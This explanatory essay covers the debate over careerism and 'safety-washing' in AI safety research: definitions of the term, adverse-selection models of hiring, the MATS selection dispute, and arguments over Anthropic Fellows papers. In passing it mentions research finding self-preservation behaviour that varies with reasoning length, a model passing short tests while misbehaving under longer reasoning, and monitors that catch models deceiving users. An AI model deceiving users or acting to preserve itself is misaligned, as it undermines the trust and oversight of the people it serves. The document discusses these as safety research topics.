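# Careerism and safety-washing: the dispute over researchers who relabel their work as AI safety

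## What the charges are and where they came from

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because they pursue goals their developers never intended. Until a few years ago, few people worked on it, and it carried little prestige. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalled in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics dismissed the field's central worry, that very capable systems might escape human control, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI models, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic". Applications to MATS, a large fellowship that places new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly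 called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

AI safety offers jobs, grants and status, and a dispute has developed over who is getting them. Critics charge that some researchers relabel work they were already doing as "safety", that some join the field for the pay, and that some use a safety job to get into a different one. Their opponents answer that research should be judged by its results, and that guessing at other people's motives is unreliable and unfair.

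Estimates of the field's size depend on what is counted. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put it at about 1,100 full-time workers, with 600 in technical safety and 500 in policy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It counted only staff at organisations known for safety work, so it missed academics who study the subject elsewhere. The number of papers has grown much faster. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It found 9 safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, a rise from 0.3% to 8.3% of the total, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. Most of the growth came from outside dedicated safety organisations. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them.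 The model sorted papers by title and abstract, which is where researchers would relabel old work, so the count doesn't separate newcomers' new projects from their relabelled ones. Safety teams remain a small part of the companies that build AI, with less than 5% of staff at every large developer listed in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

### Four kinds of research

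The charges make sense only to a reader who knows roughly who studies what. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, such as solve harder mathematics problems. Safety research includes work on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to repeat back whatever answer the user seems to prefer. Reducing it makes the model less likely to mislead people. Fairness research deals with bias and discrimination, for example by checking whether a model's decisions on loan applications change with the applicant's age, gender or race. People disagree about whether fairness work counts as part of safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared tests of all three kinds.

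Dual-use research advances both safety and capabilities, and the standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they preferred. Safety researchers took up the method to get systems to do what people want, but it also made models far more useful, and developers everywhere adopted it. *A genealogy of AI safety* counted 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributed the rise to its having changed from a safety topic into ordinary practice. A person who worked on it throughout would have moved from one field to another while still working on the same method.

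Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because the same change can affect both safety and capability. Ren and colleagues point out that a more capable system makes fewer random mistakes but could also do more damage if used maliciously. Training a system to satisfy people's preferences may make it better behaved, but people prefer clever assistants, so the same training may simply make it cleverer. Ren and colleagues contrast this with ordinary computing, where engineers can usually distinguish making a program faster from making it more secure. They want safety researchers to aim for differential safety progress, which is improvement in safety beyond what greater capability brings by itself. By that standard, a project can make models safer and still contribute little as safety research if the next, larger model would have brought the same improvement.

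### Three separate charges

People who complain about careerism or safety-washing often have more than one complaint in mind, and these need to be considered separately because they concern different things and require different evidence.

The charge of relabelling is that a researcher calls an existing line of research "safety" and goes on studying the same thing. One could check it by comparing papers from before and after the change of name. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked about the pressures in a 2024 paper on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers and has become a fashionable part of safety research. Transformer quotes them as writing, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." The joke doesn't show whether the academics who embraced the topic took up new work or only a new name, and only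 the latter would be relabelling.

A different charge is that people entered safety research for money or status rather than out of concern about risk. Evidence on this is harder to get because it depends largely on what people report about themselves. The remaining charge is that people use a safety post as a step to another job, typically one building more capable systems. Employment records can show that someone left a safety team for a product team, but not that they had planned to.

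"Careerism" means choosing work mainly for pay, status or later jobs. The word covers both the motive and the use of a job as a stepping stone, which is one reason people confuse the two. A reader did so in a comment on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished draft on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader charged that a sizeable group in AI safety defends the big AI companies because its members profit financially, or because they have shaped themselves into the kind of person a top lab would hire. The comment gives no evidence that would establish either accusation.

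None of the charges implies another. An engineer might join a safety team because it pays well and looks good on a résumé, then build a monitor that catches a model deceiving its users. That engineer is a careerist, but has relabelled nothing and has done useful safety work. A researcher who is deeply worried about AI risk might accept a lower salary to work on it, then develop a training method whose only real effect is to make models better at answering questions. The researcher's motive is good, but the work helps only capabilities.

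Relabelling can be innocent too. Someone who has spent ten years studying why image classifiers fail on unfamiliar pictures may read the safety literature, decide that this was a safety problem all along, and say so in their next grant application. Even if they are sincere, the new label is misleading if the work doesn't reduce risk. A safety job can also become a stepping stone without being planned as one. Someone may join a safety team out of worry, do good work for three years, and leave for a better-paid product job when their rent goes up. In a tally of job moves, they would look the same as someone who had meant to leave from the start.

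### From greenwashing to safety-washing

The word "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", the environmentalists' term for a company presenting itself or its products as better for the environment than they are. Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) is a short post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. It begins with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California owned by the oil company Chevron, which spends little on the preserve but has spent many millions on television advertisements about it. (Scholl warns that the figures come from a book hostile to the company.) Scholl's other example is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse their towels. He guesses that these signs do slightly more good than harm and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care. So as Scholl uses the term, something can be greenwashing even if it does some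 good and some of the people involved are sincere.

Scholl then predicts that as AI alignment (the part of safety research concerned with getting systems to pursue the goals people intend) attracts more money and attention, more people will have an incentive to portray "themselves or their projects" misleadingly as helping with it. This includes individual researchers as well as firms. The post's only example is a company that had set out to train models to use every API in the world (an API is the interface through which one program operates another). The company described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the project would collect feedback about what people want and let AI systems take the real-world actions that people often wish they could take. Scholl thought it more likely to do harm than good, but admitted to having spoken to nobody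 at the company and to knowing its plans only from its website. The case is therefore decent evidence that someone was selling a capabilities project as safety, but it doesn't show what the people there believed.

Scholl proposed "safety-washing" as a new term, but it may already have been in use. A reader replied that it had been familiar among people working on AI ethics in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack. Scholl answered that a search of LessWrong and Google before writing had turned up little, and that the term was a natural one to coin. The reader's recollection is the only evidence for the earlier date, but it is plausible. If it is right, the term began among people whose main concerns differed from what LessWrong users mean by safety.

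Another reader of the post had left a well-paid job to become a trainee working on AI policy in the European Parliament. The reader admitted coming to think that the real aim had been to do something that *looked* like contributing to AI safety. The theory of change, or account of how the work would reduce risk, had been strained at best. The reader had a financial reason not to make the move, and had deceived nobody else.

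A second post, *Beware safety-washing*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 January 2023. Its author had drafted it before noticing Scholl's. It focuses on companies and defines safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company. It says a company can do this by picking whichever approach to safety suits it, by talking about "safety" when it means that its model is inoffensive, or by showing off a safety team to the press while giving the team little power. One of the harms it lists is that people who want to reduce risk may take jobs at a harmful company because they have misunderstood what it does.

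One lasting objection in the replies was that anyone can look up a firm's carbon emissions, but nobody yet knows the right approach to AI safety, so people could use the word "safety-washing" to attack anyone who favours a different approach. The author agreed that this would be bad, but doubted that people know the right answers about climate or farming quite as well as the objector assumed. That only partly answers the objection, because people who disagree about climate policy can still measure carbon in tonnes, while safety researchers in 2023 had no comparable unit.

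Transformer has since applied the word to company leaders who warn that their own technology could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the responsible people to build it. The draft *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* applies it to governments that pay lip service to safety at summits.

### Three definitions

At least three definitions of safety-washing are now in use. The publicity definition is the closest to greenwashing. Under it, a company's wish for good press leads to no research, fake research, or safety-themed research by people who mostly don't care about the risk, and safety improves little. The person who gave this definition in a 2025 LessWrong argument held that intent is part of the meaning. Others there disagreed, arguing that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming, and Scholl's example of the earnest hoteliers supports their view.

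Ren and colleagues gave "safety-washing" the technical sense of presenting an improvement in capabilities as an advance in safety. This usually involves a safety test that mostly measures general ability, which they checked for by comparing scores across dozens of models. LessWrong writers sometimes call the test itself safety-washed, though strictly such a test only makes the misrepresentation easy. Ren and colleagues state that people can exploit the confusion "intentionally or not".

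The incentive definition came from the same 2025 argument, which was about papers from a company's fellowship programme. It covers AI company safety research that is skewed by the employer's financial and reputational interests. Either the mistakes tend to favour the company, or those interests explain the work better than a neutral concern about risk would. The skew may be unconscious, and no single person need be responsible for it.

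| Definition | What it judges | What would support the charge | Intent required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity with little safety effect | What an organisation tells the public | Loud claims beside research that does little to reduce risk | Disputed: yes for the person who formulated it, no for critics |
| General ability passed off as safety (Ren and colleagues) | A reported gain in safety | Test scores that rise and fall with general ability | No |
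| Research bent by an employer's incentives | How researchers choose and reason about their work | Errors that keep favouring the employer | No |

All three definitions cover work that someone presents as AI safety but that does little to reduce risk. They can still lead to different conclusions about the same case. Suppose a researcher at an AI company, sincerely worried about the technology, trains a larger model, sees its score on a truthfulness test go up, and reports progress on safety. If the publicity definition requires intent, this is an honest mistake. Ren and colleagues would count it as safety-washing whatever the researcher believed, provided the test mostly tracks general ability. Under the incentive definition, the answer depends on whether the researcher would have made the same mistake at a university, with no employer to please. The person who proposed that definition conceded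 that such cases are hard to judge, because people are good at deceiving themselves.

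## The view that money and prestige draw in the wrong people

Critics who worry about careerism base their case on adverse selection, in which an attractive offer draws more of the applicants it was not meant for when nobody can tell the applicants apart. They can make this case without accusing any particular researcher of bad faith. Economists developed the theory for hospitals, schools and charities, where employers also want people who care about the work.

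### When motives are hidden

Besley and Ghatak explain in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) why an employer should care about workers' motives. In their model, a worker's effort, *e*, is the probability that a project succeeds. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2. Success is worth π to the employer, who pays the worker a bonus *b* for it. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction θ from success, while θ is zero for someone who cares only about money. The worker's best choice of effort is *e* = *b* + θ. If the worker has no good offer elsewhere, the employer's best choice of bonus is (π − θ)/2, or zero if θ is larger than π.

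Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies effort of 0.3. A committed worker with θ = 0.2 works harder for a smaller bonus, supplying effort of 0.4 for a bonus of 0.2. But Besley and Ghatak assume that everyone can see each worker's type. In their model, workers end up with employers who share their mission, and there is no adverse selection.

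Delfgaauw and Dur (2007), in *Signaling and screening of workers' motivation*, drop that assumption. In their model, a firm has one vacancy and advertises a wage. Workers differ only in how much they would enjoy the job, some never see the advertisement, and applying takes effort. A worker applies if the chance of being hired times the gain from having the job is at least as large as the effort of applying. Keen workers gain more from the job at any wage, so a low wage attracts only them. As the wage rises, less keen workers start to apply too.

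If the firm can see how motivated applicants are, the extra applicants do no harm, because it hires the most motivated one. They are even useful, since the most motivated person in the country may not have seen the advertisement. If the firm can't see motivation, it has to pick at random, and every increase in the wage lowers the expected motivation of the person it hires. Asking applicants how motivated they are doesn't help unless they can prove it, because, as Delfgaauw and Dur point out, they would all claim to be as motivated as possible.

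The best wage balances the risk of leaving a post empty against the risk of hiring someone with little enthusiasm for the work. A firm that offers the lowest wage anyone would accept will often fail to fill the vacancy, so the argument does not support paying as little as possible.

The model can be applied to AI safety by replacing the wage with everything an applicant gets out of a post, including prestige and a good line on a résumé. But it assumes that every worker has the same alternative to the job, which fits AI safety badly. Machine learning researchers can often choose a better-paid job in capabilities research, so someone who wanted only money would usually skip safety. Adverse selection should therefore be worst where a safety post is the best offer an ambitious person can get, as with a training fellowship just after university.

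The theory also allows for better outcomes. In *The Lemons Problem in a Labor Market with Intrinsic Motivation*, Barigozzi and Raggi (2017) model workers who can hide both their skill and their motivation. Higher pay can attract people who are more skilled but less motivated, as the critics expect, but it can also attract people who are better or worse on both counts. Those last two outcomes are possible only if skill and motivation tend to go together. So the critics have to assume that the ablest potential applicants are not also the most concerned about safety, and economic theory can't establish that.

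### An invented example

Suppose a training programme has 200 applicants for 40 places. Half apply because they are concerned about AI risk, and the rest want a good job. The selectors choose on technical skill alone, and skill is unrelated to motive. The fellows will then have roughly the same mix of motives as the applicants, so about 20 of the 40 will have come because of the risk.

The programme then becomes prestigious, attracts 1,000 applicants and expands to 120 places. The number of applicants driven by concern rises from 100 to 150, but they now make up only 15% of the pool, so they get about 15% of the places, or 18. The programme has tripled in size but trains two fewer of the people it most wanted. Its acceptance rate has fallen from 20% to 12%, and if the newcomers are as able as the earlier applicants, the average fellow is also more skilled. Someone who looked only at the acceptance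 rate and average skill would conclude that the programme was getting better.

The fall from 20 to 18 depends on the numbers I chose for it.

With 134 places instead of 120, or 167 concerned applicants instead of 150, the number would not have fallen. The drop in their share is much harder to avoid, as a few variations show.

| Assumption | Concerned fellows among the first 40 | Concerned fellows among the later 120 |
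|---|---|---|
| Selection ignores motive, as above | 20 (50%) | 18 (15%) |
| Prestige brings 100 more concerned applicants, not 50 | 20 (50%) | 24 (20%) |
| A concerned applicant is twice as likely to get a place | 27 (67%) | 31 (26%) |
| A concerned applicant is half as likely to get a place | 13 (33%) | 10 (8%) |
| Selectors can see motive and choose on it | 40 (100%) | 120 (100%) |

The share of fellows motivated by the risk will fall unless selectors can detect applicants' motives. If researchers mostly work alone, a funder should care about the number of good ones rather than their share, since the others cost only their stipends. The share matters a great deal if fellows learn from each other and later choose the next fellows. The example also treats motive as fixed, although someone who came for the job may start to worry about the risk after three months with people who already do.

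### The argument over MATS

In November 2025 Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, published *AI safety undervalues founders* on LessWrong. Kidd wanted the field to grow much faster by starting new organisations, and admitted to not really understanding the worry that growth would dilute the field's quality. Kidd argued that if outreach brought in weaker people, funders and the more advanced training programmes could keep their standards high, and that funders could cut back their grants as a last resort.

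Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, replied that those filters would fail. Applicants in the economists' model hide their motives but otherwise behave well. Habryka expected people who felt unfairly shut out to turn against the selectors and, in the worst case, to try to damage the field's judgement so that they could get in. His essay *Paranoia*, published in the same period, uses the standard example of a used-car market. Buyers who can't spot defective cars offer less for all of them, so owners of good cars stop selling and the average quality falls further. Buyers can fix this by having cars inspected, unless the dealer also owns the inspection business. A similar problem might arise for a fellowship if an applicant had a glowing reference from an earlier programme whose selectors they had also learned to please.

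Kidd answered that rejected applicants had put little pressure on MATS to lower its standards, which had risen with every round for four years. Habryka was astonished and thought the median participant had obviously been getting worse for several rounds. By the end of the programme, Habryka wrote, half of the participants "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk", meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Habryka thought the participants were perhaps better machine learning researchers than before, but worse contributors to the field.

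Kidd replied that MATS had become more selective. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. It accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% for winter 2026. Kidd also reported that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all risen.

Habryka was right that the acceptance rate doesn't settle the question, because a wave of applicants drawn by prestige would lower it too. In the invented programme, it fell while the share of concerned fellows collapsed. Kidd agreed that the figure wasn't meant as a rebuttal in itself. The mentors' ratings are better evidence, but Habryka suspected that they had risen because MATS now had more mentors who wanted only machine learning skill. The organisations with the most money want to hire people with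 that skill, and the jobs they offer are among the best paid and most prestigious anywhere. A programme that judges itself by ratings and placements will drift towards supplying those organisations.

Kidd largely accepted that description. More and more mentors did care mainly about how well a fellow carries out research, and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy. Kidd called this "a feature, not a bug". The average fellow spent more time running experiments and less time reading about strategy than three years earlier, which Kidd also thought was good. Reading groups and workshops on strategy had never drawn much interest. Habryka accepted that people can often learn strategy on the job, but was gloomy about recruiting people who don't seem to care deeply about the risk.

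So the two agreed about much of what had changed at MATS but disagreed about whether it was a loss. Kidd's observation about "Connectors", MATS's label for fellows who are good at developing new theoretical ideas, matches the pattern in the table. Kidd thought that their share had fallen while their number had generally risen.

Kidd said, based on personal experience, that the claim about half the fellows was wrong. Habryka was also relying on experience, and neither had tested anyone. Simon Lermen, a fellow in the fourth and eighth rounds, commented in the same thread that the claim was "sadly somewhat true". Lermen said that some people in the eighth round seemed to have no particular concern about existential risk, or never to have thought about it, but believed that most were very concerned. In a poll Lermen ran during that round, a significant minority had pre-ordered a new book by Eliezer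 Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers to argue that AI could kill everyone.

Lermen's account supports a milder charge than Habryka's. It is also only weak evidence of a decline, because Lermen remembered people with a very intense concern about the risk as exceptions in both rounds. The eighth round had fewer people who greatly impressed Lermen, but the fourth had more who were very incompetent. One definite change was that fellows in the eighth round didn't have to take an online course in the basics of AI safety before they started, as those in the fourth had. This may explain some of the ignorance that Habryka noticed. Not knowing the argument for existential risk is also poor evidence of careerism, since a worried engineer may never have read the literature and a careerist could learn the argument in an evening.

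Someone replying to Lermen suggested that comparing averages might be a mistake. If a few outstanding people do most of the good, an early round with some brilliant fellows and some hopeless ones could have achieved more than a later round of uniformly solid ones. The replier called this mostly armchair reasoning.

Another commenter offered an explanation that doesn't involve money or prestige. The first rounds of MATS drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years and wanted something like a summer internship. Most of them have now taken part, so later and larger rounds must take newcomers. That would lower the share of long-committed fellows even if nobody had applied to advance a career. The change should not all be attributed to adverse selection, though a program can run out of committed applicants and attract uncommitted ones at the same time.

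The share matters more if newcomers learn the field's ideas from the people already in it. A commenter compared the problem to "Eternal September", the name for the point when new users began joining online discussion groups faster than existing users could teach them the customs. When a field grows slowly, each intake has time to learn its ideas and teach them to the next. On this view, the harm to the invented programme is greater than the drop from 20 concerned fellows to 18, because those 18 now work among 102 colleagues with other priorities.

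Kidd and Habryka also disagreed about what happens when people found organisations. Habryka predicted that young people encouraged to start something in "AI safety" would typically end up selling AI companies training environments, which are simulated tasks used to train models, with only a vague connection to safety. Kidd knew of two such start-ups that had come out of the AI safety world, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. These figures are the closest thing to a count in the exchange, and they favour Kidd. Habryka replied that selling training environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such start-ups would appear within a year or two.

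### Sincere people and safe projects

Some critics think that status harms the field even when everyone who enters it is sincere. People who care about AI risk also need jobs, and employers find some kinds of work easier to judge than others. In a three-month fellowship, measuring how often a model gives in to a user's pressure will almost certainly produce a chart and perhaps a paper, while trying to work out what it would mean for a model to have a goal will probably produce some notes. A fellow may believe that the second question matters more and still choose the first, because the next employer will ask to see results.

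A MATS mentor described this problem in the discussion of Kidd's post. Most projects at a recent poster session had seemed shallow to the mentor, and few seemed to be heading towards a deep understanding of how intelligence works. Mentors may want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully, but fellows' careers benefit most from legible projects, whose value an outsider can quickly see. The mentor had spent most of a three-month internship in 2017 sitting and thinking about AI safety. The internship produced some blog posts and nothing very legible, but it probably helped the mentor think more deeply afterwards. For the latest round, the mentor deliberately picked people who would be happy to do the same.

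This mentor didn't share Habryka's main concern. The mentor wanted people with a strong wish to understand how intelligence works, and saw caring about existential risk as at best a rough sign of that wish. If the mentor is right, a programme could admit only people who are deeply worried about AI and still produce shallow research, because the pressure comes from what fellows need when it ends.

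It is unclear how strong the pressure is. One commenter thought that fellows neglected strategy workshops because they had to compete for funding to stay on. Kidd replied that MATS had given 75% of the previous round a six-month extension, so the competition might not be very fierce. Even with those odds, a fellow who expects the decision to depend on visible output has reason to produce some.

Other commenters thought that money and prestige also influence whole organisations. One argued that a start-up eventually learns from its customers whether its product is any good, whereas a safety non-profit gets its feedback mainly from funders, the big AI companies and what carries prestige in the San Francisco Bay Area, where those companies shape much of the culture. Another said that people recruited to a hard problem tend to end up working on an easier, useless one, and accused MATS of having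 "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on real technical problems. Kidd explained that this referred to two mentors, and that a selection committee had found the decision difficult. The critic confirmed meaning those two, regretted the comment's tone and called MATS the most impressively run organisation they had come across, but still disagreed with most of the field about which problems are real.

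Kidd's own post relies on the same mechanism. It argues that safety has too few founders because the field gives researchers more status and better pay, so capable people do research when they could have started an organisation. Kidd and the critics therefore agree that prestige influences even sincere people's choices, but they disagree about which choices it should encourage.

Funders can counter the incentive to choose easy projects, and at least one has tried. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving could quickly think of around $40 million in grants over about a year for mathematically ambitious work by people who knew the literature on AI risk and wanted to reduce it. The incentive remains, since a researcher can often earn far more at an AI company for less ambitious work, but such funding makes grants less to blame for it. Legible projects also have merits. A beginner working on a narrow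 question quickly learns whether an idea has failed, while someone who spends three months on a grand one may learn very little about whether they are good at research.

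## The view that research should be judged by its results

Some safety researchers think arguing about motives misses the point. Even if prestige attracts ambitious people, a funder still has to decide whether a piece of work makes AI less dangerous, and knowing why its author took the job doesn't help much. If someone finds a flaw in a safety test because they want a promotion, the test is still flawed, and everyone who relies on it is better off knowing.

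Results are also easier to check than motives. Other people can read a paper, rerun its experiments and ask whether its tests measure what they are meant to measure. They can't check a person's reasons for joining a fellowship in the same way, and that person may not understand those reasons very well either. One LessWrong user who was considering a fellowship at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, noticed a strong urge to do work that others would respect, but was also close to concluding that all of their own ideas for short projects would do more harm than good. A selector would have struggled to classify this applicant as either a careerist or someone sincerely worried about AI.

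Ambition can produce good work too. In Besley and Ghatak's model, even a worker who cares only about money puts in effort when success earns a bonus. But this requires an employer who can recognise success. Judging by results is also little help to a programme choosing among applicants who have just left university and have no results to show, which is where adverse selection should be worst. The view is most convincing when applied to research that already exists.

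### Six papers from the Anthropic Fellows Program

In August 2025, LessWrong users argued over whether some papers from an Anthropic fellowship were safety research. Anthropic had launched the fellowship as the "Anthropic Fellows Program for AI Safety Research", with 10 to 15 places in its pilot. An Anthropic researcher had urged people to apply, praising the quality of the research and saying the programme was probably one of the company's main sources of recruits for safety jobs. A commenter named Joseph replied that two of the last round's six papers were not about AI safety, and that applicants should try to avoid such projects.

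One of the two was *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, which found that models that write out their reasoning sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. Joseph acknowledged that a section on alignment showed this pattern on a test of self-preservation, but thought most of the paper had nothing to do with safety. Anthropic reported that most models behaved stably on the safety tasks however long they reasoned. Because of the exceptions, it recommended testing models at every length of reasoning, not only short ones. This advice is useful because a model could pass a test when it reasons briefly and still misbehave when it reasons for longer, but it is a small part of the paper.

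The other was *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, which introduced a way to train a model on tasks without anyone supplying the right answers, by looking for a set of answers that predict one another well. Joseph called this "one of the most capability-improving things you could research", and pointed out that the paper's abstract presented the method as a way to improve the training of leading models.

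Joseph had heard two arguments for counting the second paper as safety research. The first was that the authors had used their method to make a model more truthful, helpful and harmless. Joseph looked at the tests behind this claim. The truthfulness test covers common misconceptions, so a model can do well by knowing the facts, whether or not it is honest. The test for helpfulness and harmlessness consists almost entirely of innocent requests. The paper's own example is a request for a medium-level sudoku puzzle, and it is hard to see how such requests could measure harmlessness. This criticism shows the results-based approach at its best, because any reader can check it without knowing anything about the authors.

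The second argument was that the method contributes to scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check. Joseph objected that the method only makes answers consistent with each other, and a system with bad goals can be perfectly consistent. Another commenter spelled out how the method might help all the same:

- People can label good behaviour on easy tasks, but reliable labels for hard tasks cost too much.
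- Cheap, unreliable labels would teach a model most of the skills it needs, but would also teach it to exploit the errors in the labels.
- The new method teaches the skills without using those labels.
- If good behaviour is the most natural way to extend what the model learned on the easy tasks, and if the method finds the most natural extension, the model will behave well on the hard ones.

The commenter found this fairly plausible but called both assumptions in the last step sketchy. Joseph's objection concerns the same step. So the dispute was about the paper's theory of change rather than anyone's sincerity, and further experiments could help settle it.

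A commenter named Thomas defended the programme without directly contesting Joseph's judgement. Thomas counted one of the six projects as not primarily about safety and another as dual-use, and considered that a good ratio. Thomas argued that research often turns out differently than planned, and that a few successes matter more than the average project. The inverse-scaling work was part of a years-long effort that had started at FAR AI, a safety research organisation. If the fellows had held back their paper because its most interesting findings weren't about safety, the safety findings would have gone unpublished too. Thomas also estimated that investment in capabilities was about 30 times investment in safety, and concluded that a little more capabilities research made no great difference. Thomas would have felt differently in the middle of a ten-year ban on such research.

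The 30-to-1 estimate is a reason to think the harm was small, but it doesn't make the two papers safety research. It also gives every capabilities paper about the same weight. If Joseph was right that the second paper's topic was among the most useful for making models more capable, its share of the total is a poor measure of its effect.

Joseph answered that applicants to a programme with "AI safety" in its name deserved to know that a sixth of the projects might not be safety work, and asked whether this wasn't a central example of safety-washing. Joseph later added that the researchers had probably not done it intentionally. Thomas thought that neither the publicity definition nor the one based on misleading tests applied. Thomas counted at least four of the six projects as aimed at safety and would have argued for about 5.25, presumably by giving partial credit. The mentors, in Thomas's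 view, cared about safety, and the work would probably do some good. The dual-use paper had safety applications and was, in Thomas's words, "advertised as capabilities".

Joseph also counted four of the six papers as safety papers, so the two agreed that most of the round's work was aimed at safety. That is a good answer to anyone who calls the whole programme a sham, but a weaker one to Joseph, who had complained about only two papers. The point about advertising is right as far as the abstract goes, because a machine learning researcher who read it would know what the method was for. An applicant who had read only the programme's name would not. Thomas's remark that the mentors care about safety is evidence about motive, which the results-based view was not supposed to need.

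Six papers are also a small sample. Anthropic has since reported that more than 200 fellows have taken part and that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. A former MATS participant remembered several projects there that were "just capabilities", though surely fewer than one in six, and wanted someone to work out the proportion. The same person warned that counting papers is a bad method, because a few papers have most of the impact and nobody can tell which ones soon after publication. This is a problem for the results-based view, because a paper's effect on risk can take years to show even if its results can be inspected immediately.

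### The tobacco comparison

Another defender, who knew some of the papers' authors, objected to the word "safety-washing". Joseph disagreed with the authors about their theory of change and could have called the papers bad safety research. The defender thought "safety-washing" sounded more like a personal attack on the researchers and their motives, and was fairly confident that the attack was unfair.

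Oliver Habryka, the critic of MATS, disagreed. Habryka argued that Anthropic and its competitors have billions of dollars at stake, and that people would be suspicious of such research in any other industry, as they would be of "safety researchers" studying cigarette safety at a tobacco company. Habryka had not looked at the two papers and made no claim about the people who wrote them, but objected to treating a suspicion of commercial bias as a personal attack. If people do that, they will demand more proof of bias than of other explanations, and the bias will be harder to discover.

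The defender replied that accusing a tobacco scientist of hiding evidence for commercial reasons is obviously a personal attack, but a justified one if the evidence supports it. As far as the defender knew, though, tobacco scientists had not spent years in a community of people worried about cigarettes before joining a company team full of others like them. If they had, and had then published papers favourable to smoking, some of them might have been corrupt, but many would simply have been wrong because they lived in a bubble or saw distorted data. The defender thought deliberate safety-washing was a more complicated explanation than a mistake, and so needed additional evidence. Anyone alleging it would have to show that the papers were so obviously bad that only warped motives could explain them.

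Habryka doubted that the description fitted the fellows, most of whom had probably not spent years in the safety community. The defender had meant their supervisors, and did not expect junior people who wanted a job to stand up to a mentor. That preserves the argument for senior staff, but it makes the significant concession that a fellow's wish for a job can affect what they work on. Habryka also thought that starting out sincere offers little protection, since a tobacco company's statisticians had presumably spent years learning from honest professors how not to mislead people with numbers.

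Habryka's main reply was that nobody had accused anyone of *intentional* safety-washing. Most people who do harm have found a way to think of it as good, and researchers at an AI company could be skewing their work in its favour without noticing. The argument from simplicity is much weaker against that charge, because bias requires only that people tend to believe what benefits them, not that they know their work is useless for safety and hide it. The defender's own list of innocent causes, which includes bubbles and distorted data, is similar to what Habryka described. The defender called these "just another way of being wrong", and would have objected much less to a critic who said that a researcher was probably mistaken and biased, with perhaps a 10% chance of doing it on purpose.

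Someone judging a single flawed paper can ignore whether its flaws come from ordinary mistakes or from an employer's interests, because the paper is equally bad either way. The difference matters to anyone deciding what to fund next. Ordinary mistakes should go in all directions, and good criticism should correct them. If an employer's interests are biasing the research, correcting one paper will not stop the next from going wrong in the same direction, and the remedy is to have people outside the company choose or review the projects.

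It takes many papers to tell bias from ordinary mistakes. If ordinary mistakes are equally likely to favour the employer or not, two mistakes would both favour it a quarter of the time, so the two disputed papers would not establish bias even if Joseph was right about both. If at least nine out of ten mistakes favoured the employer, chance would be a poor explanation, since it would produce that result only about 1% of the time. Even then, one would have to check the work of university researchers, who may make the same mistakes because papers about more capable models are easier to publish.

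The LessWrong user who felt the urge to do respected work suspected that fellowships select for people who overlook the risks of their research. People who understand how hard it will be to control a much more intelligent system may see that a short project would backfire and decline to do it, while those who don't see this go ahead. The programme would then fill up with people who underestimate the harm they might do, even if everyone involved were sincere and there were no corruption or commercial pressure.

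The participants also disagreed about blame. One argued that removing intent from the definition would not calm anybody down, because what people resist is being held responsible, and a scientist who provides cover for a tobacco company is responsible, however well they have rationalised it. The LessWrong user just mentioned replied with the example of someone on a crowded subway car who knocks another passenger's food to the ground without noticing. A stranger who announces that they are holding this person accountable will only confuse them, but if the stranger mentions the food, the person will feel bad and help. This is a good practical reason to start with what the work did, though it assumes that the person would care. The same user acknowledged elsewhere in the discussion that someone with the wrong motives may not respond to being treated as if they had made an honest mistake.

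### Would sincere staff have resigned?

The defender also would have expected at least some true believers to quit and say so publicly if Anthropic were deliberately safety-washing, but had not heard of anyone doing this, even in private.

According to Habryka, people who had worked closely with Anthropic would describe the situation that way, but kept quiet partly because the company had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic had said it did not plan to enforce these, which Habryka did not find very reassuring. Habryka also thought public silence is weak evidence in general, since many former employees of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had known it was taking reckless risks and very few had said anything publicly. The private accounts are impossible to weigh because Habryka named nobody and gave no details.

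Silence is stronger evidence against deception when people would be more likely to expose it. Suppose there were a 90% chance that someone would have exposed a deliberate deception by now, and no chance of a false accusation. Silence would then cut the odds of a deception to a tenth. If legal worries reduced the chance of exposure to 20%, silence would cut the odds by only a fifth. Neither figure has much bearing on unconscious bias, because people rarely expose something they haven't noticed.

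On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, that two current Anthropic employees had agreed with him, and that both companies had already lost prominent staff over safety concerns.

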